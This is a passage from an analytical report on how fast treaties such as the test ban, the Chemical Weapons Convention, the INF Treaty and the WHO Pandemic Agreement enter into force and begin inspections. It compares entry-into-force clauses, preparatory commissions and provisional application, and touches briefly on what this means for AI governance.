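Even nineteen years was too optimistic for the test ban. Under this model, only four or five of the 44 states should have been left to ratify after ten years, but ten were. Some of those governments had probably decided against ratifying, at least for the time being, and the model doesn't account for them because it assumes that every state will eventually ratify.

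### When states wait for each other

Governments do not decide independently. Good relations between the major powers, for example, make many states more likely to ratify at once, which makes a named-list clause more likely to be met. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that political conditions are good, in which case each of the 44 states is 99 per cent likely to ratify, and a 10 per cent chance that they are bad, in which case each is 59 per cent likely. Each state's overall chance is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all 44 ratify is about 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they decided independently.

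A clause that requires a set number of ratifications is less likely to be met if the same conditions affect many states' decisions. If all 130 states made the same decision, the chance of reaching 65 ratifications would fall from 99 per cent to 60, the same as the chance that any one of them ratifies. Treating states as independent therefore exaggerates the difference between this clause and one that lists the states that must ratify, though one state's firm refusal can still block only the clause with the list.

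Some governments make their own ratification depend on another country's. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged that China was very likely to ratify the test ban once the United States did. Pakistan had said it would sign once India did, and India's prime minister had suggested that American ratification would prompt India to act. Egypt tied its approval to peace in the Middle East. Russia likewise copied the American position when it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

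If Pakistan is waiting for India and India for the United States, neither makes progress while the Senate does nothing. But these links also mean that there are fewer separate decisions than missing ratifications. The nine states could be grouped roughly into four: the three large nuclear powers, India and Pakistan, the three Middle Eastern states, and North Korea. If each state had an independent 50 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all nine doing so would be 0.2 per cent. If each group decided as one, with the same odds, it would be about 6 per cent. Every group's real chance is probably below 50 per cent at present, but a change of policy in Washington could bring in more than one state.

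A named-list clause may itself encourage states to wait, because a state that ratifies early gets no working treaty until the last listed state joins. A listed state that refuses also does not end up outside an organisation its rivals belong to, because the organisation cannot begin without it. The Senate approved the CWC in 1997 with a start date approaching, but it faced no such deadline when it rejected the test-ban treaty two years later. Opponents argued that nobody could verify the ban and that the United States could not maintain its nuclear deterrent without testing. These were serious objections that a deadline might not have overcome. But rejecting the test ban did not put a US council seat or trade in chemicals at risk, as rejecting the CWC would have.

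### How quickly weapons treaties gather members

The 2026 edition of the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, published yearly by Norwegian People's Aid, plots how fast five treaties on weapons of mass destruction gained members in their first ten years. Norwegian People's Aid is a humanitarian organisation that supports the newest of the five, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The TPNW kept up with the other four for about three and a half years and then fell behind. Its growth picked up some speed again after the COVID-19 pandemic and has since roughly matched that of the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT at the same age, though from a lower level.

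The table combines the Monitor's membership figures for the end of 2025 with the condition in each treaty's entry-into-force clause.

| Treaty and year of opening | Who had to ratify | Opening to entry into force | States that had ratified or joined by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | 3 named states and any 40 others | 1 year 8 months | 192 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 22 states, including 3 named | 2 years 11 months | 189 |
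| TPNW, 2017 | Any 50 | 3 years 4 months | 74 |
| CWC, 1993 | Any 65 | 4 years 3 months | 193 |
| CTBT, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | 178 |

Slow ratification does not explain why the test ban, in the last row, has not entered into force. Counting from the dates in the CTBTO report and including Russia's earlier ratification, Gabon became the 65th state to ratify on 20 September 2000. That was 1,457 days after the treaty opened for signature, ten weeks more than the CWC took to reach the same number. Under the CWC's entry-into-force clause, the test ban would have taken effect on 19 March 2001.

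This assumes that governments would have ratified at the same pace under a different clause, which is uncertain. Some might have hurried to join before the treaty took effect, as 22 did with the CWC. Others, particularly Russia, might have held back if ratifying meant giving up tests while the United States and China could still test. Even so, a delay of a year or two would have been small compared with the actual one.

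The two oldest treaties required ratification by a few named states and a minimum number of ratifications overall. The named states were the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which were also the treaties' depositaries. They had largely settled their differences before the texts opened for signature, so requiring their ratification caused little delay. The NPT was in force within twenty months. But its list left out France and China, two nuclear powers that did not join until 1992.

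### Starting without the states that matter

A low threshold lets a treaty start early but does not guarantee that the important states will have joined. The CWC was going to start whether or not the United States and Russia had ratified it. If eight of the 74 US senators who voted in favour had voted against, the ban on chemical weapons would have started without covering either of the main stockpiles.

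The TPNW did start that way. It has been in force since January 2021, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017, when the treaty opened for signature, to 9,745 at the start of 2026. The organisation argues that each new member still adds to the political pressure for disarmament. That may be true over decades, but inspectors under the treaty would have no right to enter any nuclear-armed state.

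The CWC's low threshold worked better partly because countries that stayed outside lost trade and a say in early decisions. States outside the TPNW lose little by comparison. A low threshold is therefore more likely to work when members control something that outsiders want, such as a market or a share in decisions.

A named-list clause prevents a treaty from starting without the important states, but the test ban shows the risk of waiting for them. The treaty has probably had some effect without entering into force. *30 years later* (2026), by the IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes it as still functioning because all its signatories comply. There have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty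 does not account for all of this decline, because governments had other reasons to stop testing and several had announced moratoriums before it opened for signature.

A voluntary halt is also easier to end than a binding one. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out secret tests, which both deny. On-site inspections could help settle such suspicions, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and all three countries are among the nine that have yet to ratify it.

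## Starting work before a treaty is in force

Governments can start building a treaty's organisation before the treaty enters into force. The nuclear test ban treaty is not yet in force, so its inspectors have no mandate, but its preparatory commission has 325 staff in Vienna and sensors working around the world. To start work early, states that have signed a treaty can legally create a preparatory commission or agree to apply the treaty provisionally.

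### What each device can authorise

A preparatory commission is a temporary organisation that signatory states create by resolution. The resolution does not need ratification, so the commission exists from the day they adopt it. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) is a good guide to how much signatories can delegate. That commission has the legal standing of an international organisation. It can hire staff, make agreements with governments and collect annual contributions from every signatory. It can also build the treaty's monitoring stations and data centre and operate them "provisionally".

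The commission's powers over on-site inspections are much narrower. It can draft a manual, list equipment, train people and test instruments, but it cannot send a team to a suspicious site, because a state's duty to admit inspectors comes from the treaty, which is not yet in force. Even the manuals remain drafts until the member states adopt them at their first conference after entry into force. The commission then hands its property to the new organisation and closes.

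Under provisional application, states can take on some or all of a treaty's duties, including a duty to admit inspectors, before the treaty enters into force. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for making treaties, allows this if the treaty provides for it or if the negotiating states agree to it in some other way.

Provisional application covers only the states that accept it. Unless they have agreed otherwise, any of them can end it for itself simply by telling the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. If a government needs its legislature's approval to ratify, national law may also bar it from making the same commitments provisionally, particularly where inspectors would have to enter private property.

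### Four years of preparation in The Hague

The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention created a preparatory commission on 13 January 1993, the day the treaty opened for signature, and it held its first session 26 days later. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997), the commission grew to 162 member states and did its work through more than twenty expert groups, on subjects from safety and inspection equipment to the design of the headquarters.

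The commission divided its work into two phases. In the first, a staff of 123 wrote procedures and rules and worked out what equipment the inspectors would need. The second phase was to begin with the 65th ratification and last for the 180 days until the treaty took effect. By leaving the hiring and training of inspectors to the second phase, the commission avoided paying them for years before inspections could begin.

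Hungary's ratification on 31 October 1996 started the second phase and released an extra budget of 30.4 million Dutch guilders. In early January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors began their course. By April the commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were using three-quarters of them. Its laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague, had opened in September 1996. The Netherlands provided a headquarters building free of charge, Finland donated a database for identifying chemicals, and the United States donated computers for planning inspections.

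Recruitment was still behind when the treaty took effect. Less than three weeks earlier, by 11 April, the commission had filled only 175 of its 229 authorised posts. The shortfall did not delay the first inspections much. The member states met from 6 to 23 May to appoint a director-general, adopt a budget and approve many of the commission's drafts. OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) counts the cost of inspections from 1 June 1997, 33 days after entry into force, so the first teams probably went out in early June. By the end of the year they had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries.

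The second phase suggests that the commission saved roughly seven months, the time from Hungary's ratification to 1 June (213 days). If the organisation had started hiring and training inspectors only when the treaty took effect, and had needed just as long, its first inspections would have come around the end of November 1997. UNMOVIC's eight months of preparation suggest a similar figure. The total saving was probably larger, because this estimate assumes that the procedures and equipment lists from the first phase already existed.

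The commission was less successful with questions on which governments disagreed. It took every decision by consensus and, according to its final report, could not settle a number of issues despite "considerable efforts". It passed them on to the member states. Kisselev, a Russian diplomat in The Hague, complained in *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the commission could not solve problems left over from the negotiations. He also noted that other negotiations, including those on the test ban, had taken up governments' attention since 1993.

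Some of these disagreements nearly delayed the start. The Acronym Institute reports that a dispute over the director-general's contract lasted until the early hours of the final day of the May conference. That dispute, an argument over the list of approved inspection equipment, and the American position on who should pay for inspecting the destruction of American weapons all held up the first budget. Four years of preparation had not resolved these arguments, but the conference settled enough of them in under three weeks for inspections to begin.

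The commission also had no control over whether governments would be ready. Inspectors needed each state's declaration of its weapons and chemical plants, due 30 days after the treaty entered into force. Only 31 of the 87 founding members met that deadline. By the end of 1997, membership had grown to 105, and 73 members had submitted declarations, many of them incomplete. According to the Arms Control Association, a majority of members, including the United States, were still in "technical non-compliance" a year after the treaty took effect, which had slowed its implementation.

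Inspections of weapons sites moved faster than those of industry. By mid-February 1998, within ten months of entry into force, inspectors had visited every declared weapons-related facility of the founding members at least once. In 1997 they spent 92 per cent of their working days on weapons sites, and more than three-fifths of all their working days watching the United States destroy its stockpile. Preparation had put trained people in place for this work, but the rest of the list of places to inspect depended on legislation and paperwork by national governments.

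### A working network and no right to inspect

The test-ban commission had a slower start. Diplomats had been negotiating its founding text since January 1996, and the signatories approved it on 19 November. More than 100 states attended its first session, where they were expected to agree on a four-month work programme and an initial budget of up to $4 million. The Acronym Institute reports that they made no substantive decisions and postponed the business until March. The commission's secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, almost six months after the treaty opened for signature.

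Its main task was to build the International Monitoring System, a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and passes the results to all signatories.

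By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 91 per cent of the 337 planned facilities. Certification means that a facility meets all the technical requirements and counts as operational. Of the other 28 stations, eight had their equipment but no certificate, two were under construction, five were at the contract stage and 13 had not been started. Building has nearly stopped, and the CTBTO certified one new station in 2025, an infrasound station in China.

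According to IPPNW, the network detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea has never signed the treaty, but its consent was not needed because stations in other countries could record the explosions. This is the main reason monitoring could start so long before the treaty's entry into force. Each station needs permission only from its host country, and stations elsewhere can partly cover a gap in one country.

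China and the United States have working stations on their territory, though neither has ratified the treaty. So does Russia, which hosted a course for station operators in 2025, after it had withdrawn its ratification. But the commission relies on a separate agreement with each host country, and only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed one. Of these agreements, 42 are in force. They exempt the commission's equipment from taxes and customs duties, so without one, spare parts can take longer to reach a broken station.

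The commission has so far only rehearsed on-site inspections. The treaty provides for them because sensors may leave doubt about what happened, and an inspection team would look for evidence on the ground that an explosion was nuclear. The inspection division has 33 staff. At the end of 2025 it had 96 trainees and a further 140 people on its roster, from 74 countries. The commission calls those on the roster "surrogate inspectors" because no one can be an actual inspector until the treaty is in force. They practise with the kinds of instruments they would use in a real inspection, such as gamma-ray detectors and equipment for finding underground cavities. In 2025 they tested some of these instruments at a cave system in Slovakia.

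The commission had planned a full-scale field exercise in Sri Lanka, its first since 2014, but in February 2025 Sri Lanka said it could not host it. Namibia agreed to take over, and the exercise moved to 2026. The inspection manual is still a draft after almost thirty years of work.

The commission in Vienna, which was designed to be temporary, has therefore become a permanent employer with an ageing network of stations. Its budget for 2025 was about $139 million. That year it worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified stations, and it made urgent purchases for 18 facilities that had failed or were at risk of failing. Because its treaty has no date for entry into force, trainees who qualified years ago have to take refresher tests to stay on the roster, whereas the chemical weapons commission could hire its inspectors for a known starting date.

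### Syria, August to October 2013

Syria's chemical disarmament combined an existing treaty body with provisional application and a Security Council vote. Inspectors reached the country six weeks after the attack that prompted the agreement.

| Day | Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 August | A sarin attack kills hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus |
| 22 | 12 September | Syria tells the UN Secretary-General that it is joining the Chemical Weapons Convention |
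| 24 | 14 September | Syria deposits its accession; the United States and Russia agree on a disarmament plan |
| 37 | 27 September | The OPCW's Executive Council adopts a timetable; the Security Council passes Resolution 2118 |
| 41 | 1 October | The first inspectors arrive in Damascus |
| 54 | 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria |

The first three weeks were a political crisis. The United States prepared air strikes, and on 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria accepted the next day. In a letter of 12 September, Syria said that it had passed a decree to join the convention and would meet all its obligations, according to SSPC, an Indian research institute. Five days after Russia's proposal, Russia and the United States agreed in Geneva on how the disarmament would work.

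Under the convention's normal waiting periods for a state that joins late, Syria's declaration would not have been due until mid-November. Syria offered to apply the convention provisionally in the meantime, and gave the OPCW a first list of its weapons within about a week of the Geneva agreement. The convention has no clause on provisional application, so the arrangement depended on Syria's offer and the OPCW's acceptance of it. This let inspectors arrive 13 days before Syria was formally a member, and about six weeks before its declaration would normally have been due.

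In the same decision, the OPCW's Executive Council set earlier deadlines than the treaty's usual ones. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, and Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate all its chemical weapons by mid-2014. The Council did not need to amend the convention or ask any parliament to ratify the new dates.

Within hours, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to carry out the OPCW's decision and give inspectors immediate access to any site. Syria could in principle have ended its provisional application of the treaty by deciding not to join, but the Security Council's decision would still have bound it. The resolution warned of measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but did not itself impose sanctions or authorise force.

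The OPCW and the Security Council each supplied something that the other would have needed much longer to provide. The OPCW had inspectors, laboratories and tested procedures, built up since the preparatory commission's work in the 1990s, so nobody had to recruit a team or negotiate what counted as a chemical weapon. The Security Council could immediately make the accelerated timetable binding on Syria. Inspectors were in Damascus four days after the vote, compared with 67 days for UNSCOM's first inspection and 19 for UNMOVIC's under Resolution 1441.

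Circumstances, as well as organisation, explain the speed. Syria's government, like Iraq's in 1991, consented under military threat. Russia, Syria's ally, had proposed the disarmament, so it had a reason to vote for a resolution it might otherwise have vetoed. The conflict was also much older than six weeks. Civil war had begun in 2011, there had been earlier allegations of chemical attacks, and UN investigators were already in Damascus on the day of the Ghouta attack. If the host had been less accommodating or the Council divided, the OPCW's trained inspectors would not have gone to Syria.

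The inspectors worked quickly once they arrived. By the end of October they had visited 21 of the 23 sites that Syria had declared, and Syria had disabled its declared production equipment. SSPC notes that an international coalition removed the last of the declared weapons in June 2014, about ten months after the attack. UNSCOM had needed more than three years to destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, many of which were at bombed and dangerous sites.

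But the speed of the disarmament in 2013 and 2014 depended on working from Syria's own list of its weapons. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that Syrian forces had dropped chemical weapons on the town of Talmenes in April 2014, while the removal was under way, and on Sarmin in March 2015. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in the country, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats.

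### Money, access and the incentive to ratify

Both preparatory commissions charged their members for early work rather than depending on donations. The CTBTO resolution divides the costs among signatories using the UN's scale, which mainly reflects the size of each country's economy. A signatory that has not paid within a year of receiving the bill loses its vote in the commission, but the others can do little else to make it pay.

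Two weeks before the chemical weapons treaty took effect, when its preparatory commission needed money most, 97 states still owed the commission a combined 11.3 million guilders for the second phase, more than a third of that phase's budget. The test-ban commission usually collects more of what it is owed. It had collected about 95 per cent of the dollar part of its contributions by the end of 2024, but only 84 per cent by the end of 2025. It has frozen its 2026 budget in cash terms, and signatories let it keep $12.4 million of an old surplus, mostly to maintain its monitoring network.

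The treaty makes host countries pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries have struggled to do so. Voluntary contributions from the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to keep some of these stations operating. This is sensible, but it makes part of a global system depend on the continued interest of a few governments.

Access is a harder limit, because extra money cannot buy it. A preparatory commission can operate only where a government has invited it. That is enough for most of the work of a test-ban network, because its stations can detect explosions across borders. A commission would achieve much less under a treaty whose verification depends on entering buildings. The chemical weapons commission had laboratories and trainees but no remote sensors that could replace a visit to a factory, so its inspectors could do almost none of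 their work until the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. Provisional application could let inspectors in earlier where states agree to it, but states that might be hiding something can decline unless the Security Council compels them, as it did Syria.

Early work can also make ratification seem less urgent. Eight countries, including the United States and Britain, began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally on 1 January 1948, while governments considered a charter for a larger trade organisation. The charter failed, mainly because the US Congress never approved it. The provisional agreement governed world trade for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Governments had found it easy to accept because they had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and could leave at 60 days' notice.

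This arrangement arguably worked for trade. Countries got most of the benefits they wanted, and each round of tariff cuts gave members another reason to stay. An inspectorate would fare worse if states could use existing laws to keep inspectors out, or leave two months after a request they disliked.

The test ban may have a milder version of the same problem. A signatory receives the network's data and has a say in the commission whether or not it ratifies, so ratification adds little for a government that mostly wants to know whether its rivals are testing. Ratifications slowed sharply after 2000 while the network was growing, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. The governments most willing to ratify had already done so, and those that still haven't ratified have given other reasons.

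The chemical weapons commission does not seem to have discouraged ratification, probably because it offered little to a state that signed without ratifying. It produced no stream of data, and its members knew they would lose their say when the treaty entered into force unless they had ratified it.

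## Treaties concluded in weeks or months

The partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the convention on reporting nuclear accidents in 1986 each took about three months from the opening of talks to entry into force, but neither provides for inspectors. A treaty on American and Soviet missiles took years to negotiate, but its inspectors started work less than seven months after signature. The table compares these three treaties with two slower cases, the Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the founding of the IAEA.

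| Treaty | States negotiating | Earlier groundwork | Inspection rights | Needed for entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 3 | Eight years of test-ban efforts | None | The 3 negotiating states | 87 days from the opening of the final talks to entry into force |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 62 | Regional agreements since 1963; guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | None | Any 3 states | 98 days from the opening of talks to entry into force |
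| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | Talks since 1981 | Entry to all listed missile sites | Both states | 6 years of talks, 176 days from signature to entry into force, 30 more to the first inspection |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | 81 at the final conference | Little | Wide on paper, with detailed rules left for later | Any 18 states, including 3 of 5 named | 3 years 7 months from proposal to entry into force, then several years to regular inspections |
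| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | About 190 | WHO's existing health regulations | None | Any 60 states | Almost 5 years so far; not yet open for signature |

### The convention after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries, and Sweden detected the fallout two days later. States responded with the Early Notification Convention, which obliges a state to report at once any nuclear accident that could send a significant amount of radiation across a border.

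The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986, 184 days after the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's Board of Governors had decided on 21 May to call a drafting meeting. The IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. They agreed by consensus on this convention and another on emergency assistance, and the agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September.

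The drafting meeting took only 26 of those days. Governments spent about 100 days waiting, first for the experts' session to open and then for the conference. Some of the waiting was probably useful, because delegations needed instructions from their capitals. But if governments had moved faster, the convention could perhaps have been in force by the end of the summer.

The experts could draft quickly because they had earlier agreements and guidelines to work from. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's article in the IAEA's bulletin, traces these back to a 1963 agreement on emergency assistance between four Nordic countries and the agency. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and European countries signed a number of bilateral ones from 1977. The agency issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. Much of the work in July 1986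 was deciding how much of this to make binding.

The experts disagreed most about which accidents to cover. Italy wanted states to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Iran wanted the text to mention nuclear weapons and weapons tests, and complained that two countries had prevented it. The experts compromised on Article 3, which says only that states "may" report other accidents. The Chinese, Soviet, British and American experts made announcements that Sweden's expert took to mean their governments would report weapons accidents anyway. Iran's expert had said he would block the consensus, but he did not.

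The negotiators also left the reporting threshold vague. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and would probably do the same with the phrase "radiological safety significance". Sweden expected neighbouring countries to settle details such as trigger levels among themselves. Leaving these questions open made the convention weaker, but it could take effect without answers to them.

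The convention would enter into force thirty days after only three states had consented to it, and a state could consent just by signing. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day it opened for signature. Others, including Indonesia and Iran, signed subject to ratification. A signatory could also declare that it would apply the convention provisionally.

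The Early Notification Convention's quick start meant less than the date suggests. The Soviet Union was not one of the three founding parties, and of those three only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. Membership grew later, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. The IAEA also had little to set up, because the convention only requires it to pass on reports and keep an up-to-date list of contacts in each country.

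Two other treaties negotiated through the IAEA took much longer to enter into force, although the agency provided the same kind of forum. States adopted a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. A convention on liability for nuclear damage, adopted in 1963, took until 1977. Watanabe lists only ten parties to the liability convention in 1987, so it cannot have needed many ratifications to enter into force. A low threshold does not help much if few governments want to join.

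### A test ban without inspectors

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, Soviet and British negotiators began the final talks on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text on 25 July, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The three countries' foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, when all three governments deposited their ratifications.

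The US Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19, 50 days after it was signed. Those 50 days included extensive hearings and almost three weeks of floor debate. The Senate took 41 months to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same constitutional procedure, so the procedure does not explain the longer delay.

Ten days of talks followed eight years of failed attempts. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* attributes the earlier failures to the technical problems of verification, deep disagreements about security, and the ups and downs of relations between East and West. The negotiators got past the verification problem by leaving out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections, which had worried the Soviet leadership. (It counts twelve days of negotiation rather than ten.)

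The talks also came only months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The crisis probably made both governments keener to reach an agreement, and dropping inspections gave them terms they could both accept. It is hard to say which mattered more, because both factors were present.

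The Partial Test Ban Treaty, negotiated in ten days in Moscow in 1963, let the nuclear powers continue testing underground, which they did for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban those tests too, but it is still not in force. A narrow treaty can be worthwhile if the part left out is less urgent. In 1963 it was reasonable to treat underground tests as less urgent, because atmospheric tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. But the treaty provided no inspectors, so it would not have helped a government that mainly wanted them.

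### Inspectors within seven months of signature

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is much better evidence that a treaty can bring inspections quickly. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total. The dates below come from an official American history of the inspections, available on the Federation of American Scientists website.

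| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 December 1987 | President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the treaty |
| 165 | 21 May 1988 | The two countries exchange corrected lists of missiles and sites |
| 176 | 1 June 1988 | They exchange ratifications in Moscow, and the treaty enters into force |
| 206 | 1 July 1988 | Both begin inspections |
| 265 | 29 August 1988 | Both finish the first round |

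The INF Treaty went from finished text to first inspection in 206 days, about three times as long as UNSCOM took but only about an eighth as long as the CWC. That period includes approval by both countries' legislatures. The leaders exchanged ratifications at a summit in Moscow, and the summit date may have served as a deadline, much as the CWC's fixed start date did for the US Senate in 1997.

Inspectors could examine an entire site, including the insides of buildings, containers and vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in the first 60 days American teams carried out 114 inspections, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams carried out 31. This was much faster than UNSCOM's rate, although UNSCOM had to look for weapons that Iraq was hiding. In July American inspectors also took up permanent posts at the gates of a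 Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

Inspections then continued for thirteen years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that.

Much of the speed came from preparation in the months before entry into force. The United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to run its side of the inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. By the end of June the agency had selected and trained 20 teams and sent eight to Frankfurt and four to Japan to wait for inspections to begin, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty gave the two governments only one day after entry into force to exchange lists of inspectors, so they had to choose them in advance.

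The two governments inspected each other with their own staff instead of founding an international organisation. They therefore did not need to agree on a director-general, a budget or a scale of contributions, all of which had caused trouble for the chemical weapons preparatory commission. Two governments could do the same for AI. Each would have to trust only its own inspectors, which may be easier than trusting an international staff, but other countries would have no independent findings to rely on.

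Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty knew where to go because the United States and the Soviet Union had listed their missiles and sites in a memorandum attached to the treaty. The two governments corrected the data eleven days before the treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention left declarations until after entry into force, and most founding members submitted theirs late. Because the nuclear inspections were limited to sites the treaty named, negotiators did not have to settle the rules for searching undeclared sites, an issue that held up the chemical weapons talks for years.

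But this fast finish followed a long negotiation. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, the missile that caused most of the dispute, in 1977. In December 1979 the Western alliance, NATO, adopted a plan that included talks, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. Formal negotiations opened in 1981, and the Soviet Union walked out in 1983 and returned two years later. The leaders signed the treaty almost exactly eight years after NATO adopted its plan.

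The main change was in Soviet policy, and it probably helped both negotiations. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted compulsory inspections in the chemical weapons talks. Four months later Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which involved two states and a list of missile bases. The chemical weapons talks, which involved about 40 governments and the world's chemical industry, took another five years to finish. The comparison is rough, because the INF negotiators had already settled more of their text by August 1987, but it suggests that political willingness saves more time when fewer parties have to agree and the objects to inspect are easy to identify.

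### The founding of the IAEA

An organisation with many members can be founded faster than the OPCW was. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. A conference of 81 states approved its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and the treaty entered into force in July 1957. This took three years and seven months, about a fifth of the time the CWC took.

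The Statute needed only 18 ratifications to enter into force, but these had to include at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. No single state could therefore delay the agency, but it could not start without several of the countries that had nuclear technology.

Requiring three of five named states is much safer than requiring all five. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of getting all five is only 77 per cent, but the chance of getting at least three is:

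10(0.95)³(0.05)² + 5(0.95)⁴(0.05) + (0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.999

Negotiators can therefore name important states without giving each of them a veto. But the two that stay out might include the state whose participation matters most. If the treaty is between rivals, the others may then be unwilling to accept limits, as the nuclear powers were over the test ban.

The IAEA existed in law for several years before it inspected regularly. Its Statute gave inspectors broad access, but only where the agency had supplied a project or a state had agreed to safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The Statute left the detailed rules to the Board, which adopted the first set in 1961 over opposition from India and the Soviet bloc. These rules covered only smaller reactors. Regular inspections developed during the 1960s, and most countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear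 material only after the NPT entered into force in 1970.

Founding the International Atomic Energy Agency early still helped in later crises. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, its board could call a meeting and its conference could adopt the treaty text. When the Security Council needed nuclear inspectors for Iraq in 1991, the agency already had them. A body with weak powers can save time later if states add to those powers, though nobody could have known in 1957 that they would.

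### Five years on the Pandemic Agreement

A serious crisis does not guarantee a quick treaty. In December 2021, about 22 months after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, its members decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet, adopted the text in May 2025. The agreement is still not in force because the members postponed an annex on one of the hardest questions, and states cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

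The annex is meant to set up a system for sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, their genetic sequences, and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Members had planned to present it to the Assembly in May 2026. They ran out of time and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) mentions three more sessions in January, February and March. Negotiators reported progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, but they had said much the same after earlier rounds.

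Even if they meet the target, the treaty will take effect only thirty days after its 60th ratification. If states could sign from mid-2027 and then ratified as quickly as they did the CWC, it would enter into force around 2031, more than nine years after the talks began. Governments might ratify faster if another pandemic threatened, or more slowly if their interest kept fading.

The dispute is mainly over how to share pathogen data and the vaccines developed from it. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries could then be sharing their data without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. The Early Notification Convention required much less of governments. Reporting an accident may be embarrassing, but it is a small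 burden, and every state might one day need a warning from its neighbours.

Urgency also fades after a disaster. The IAEA's Board acted 25 days after Chernobyl, and the experts finished within four months of the accident. By September 2026, the acute phase of COVID-19 was years in the past. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026), an article for the non-governmental Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. That position is defensible for a government that expects to live with the rules for decades.

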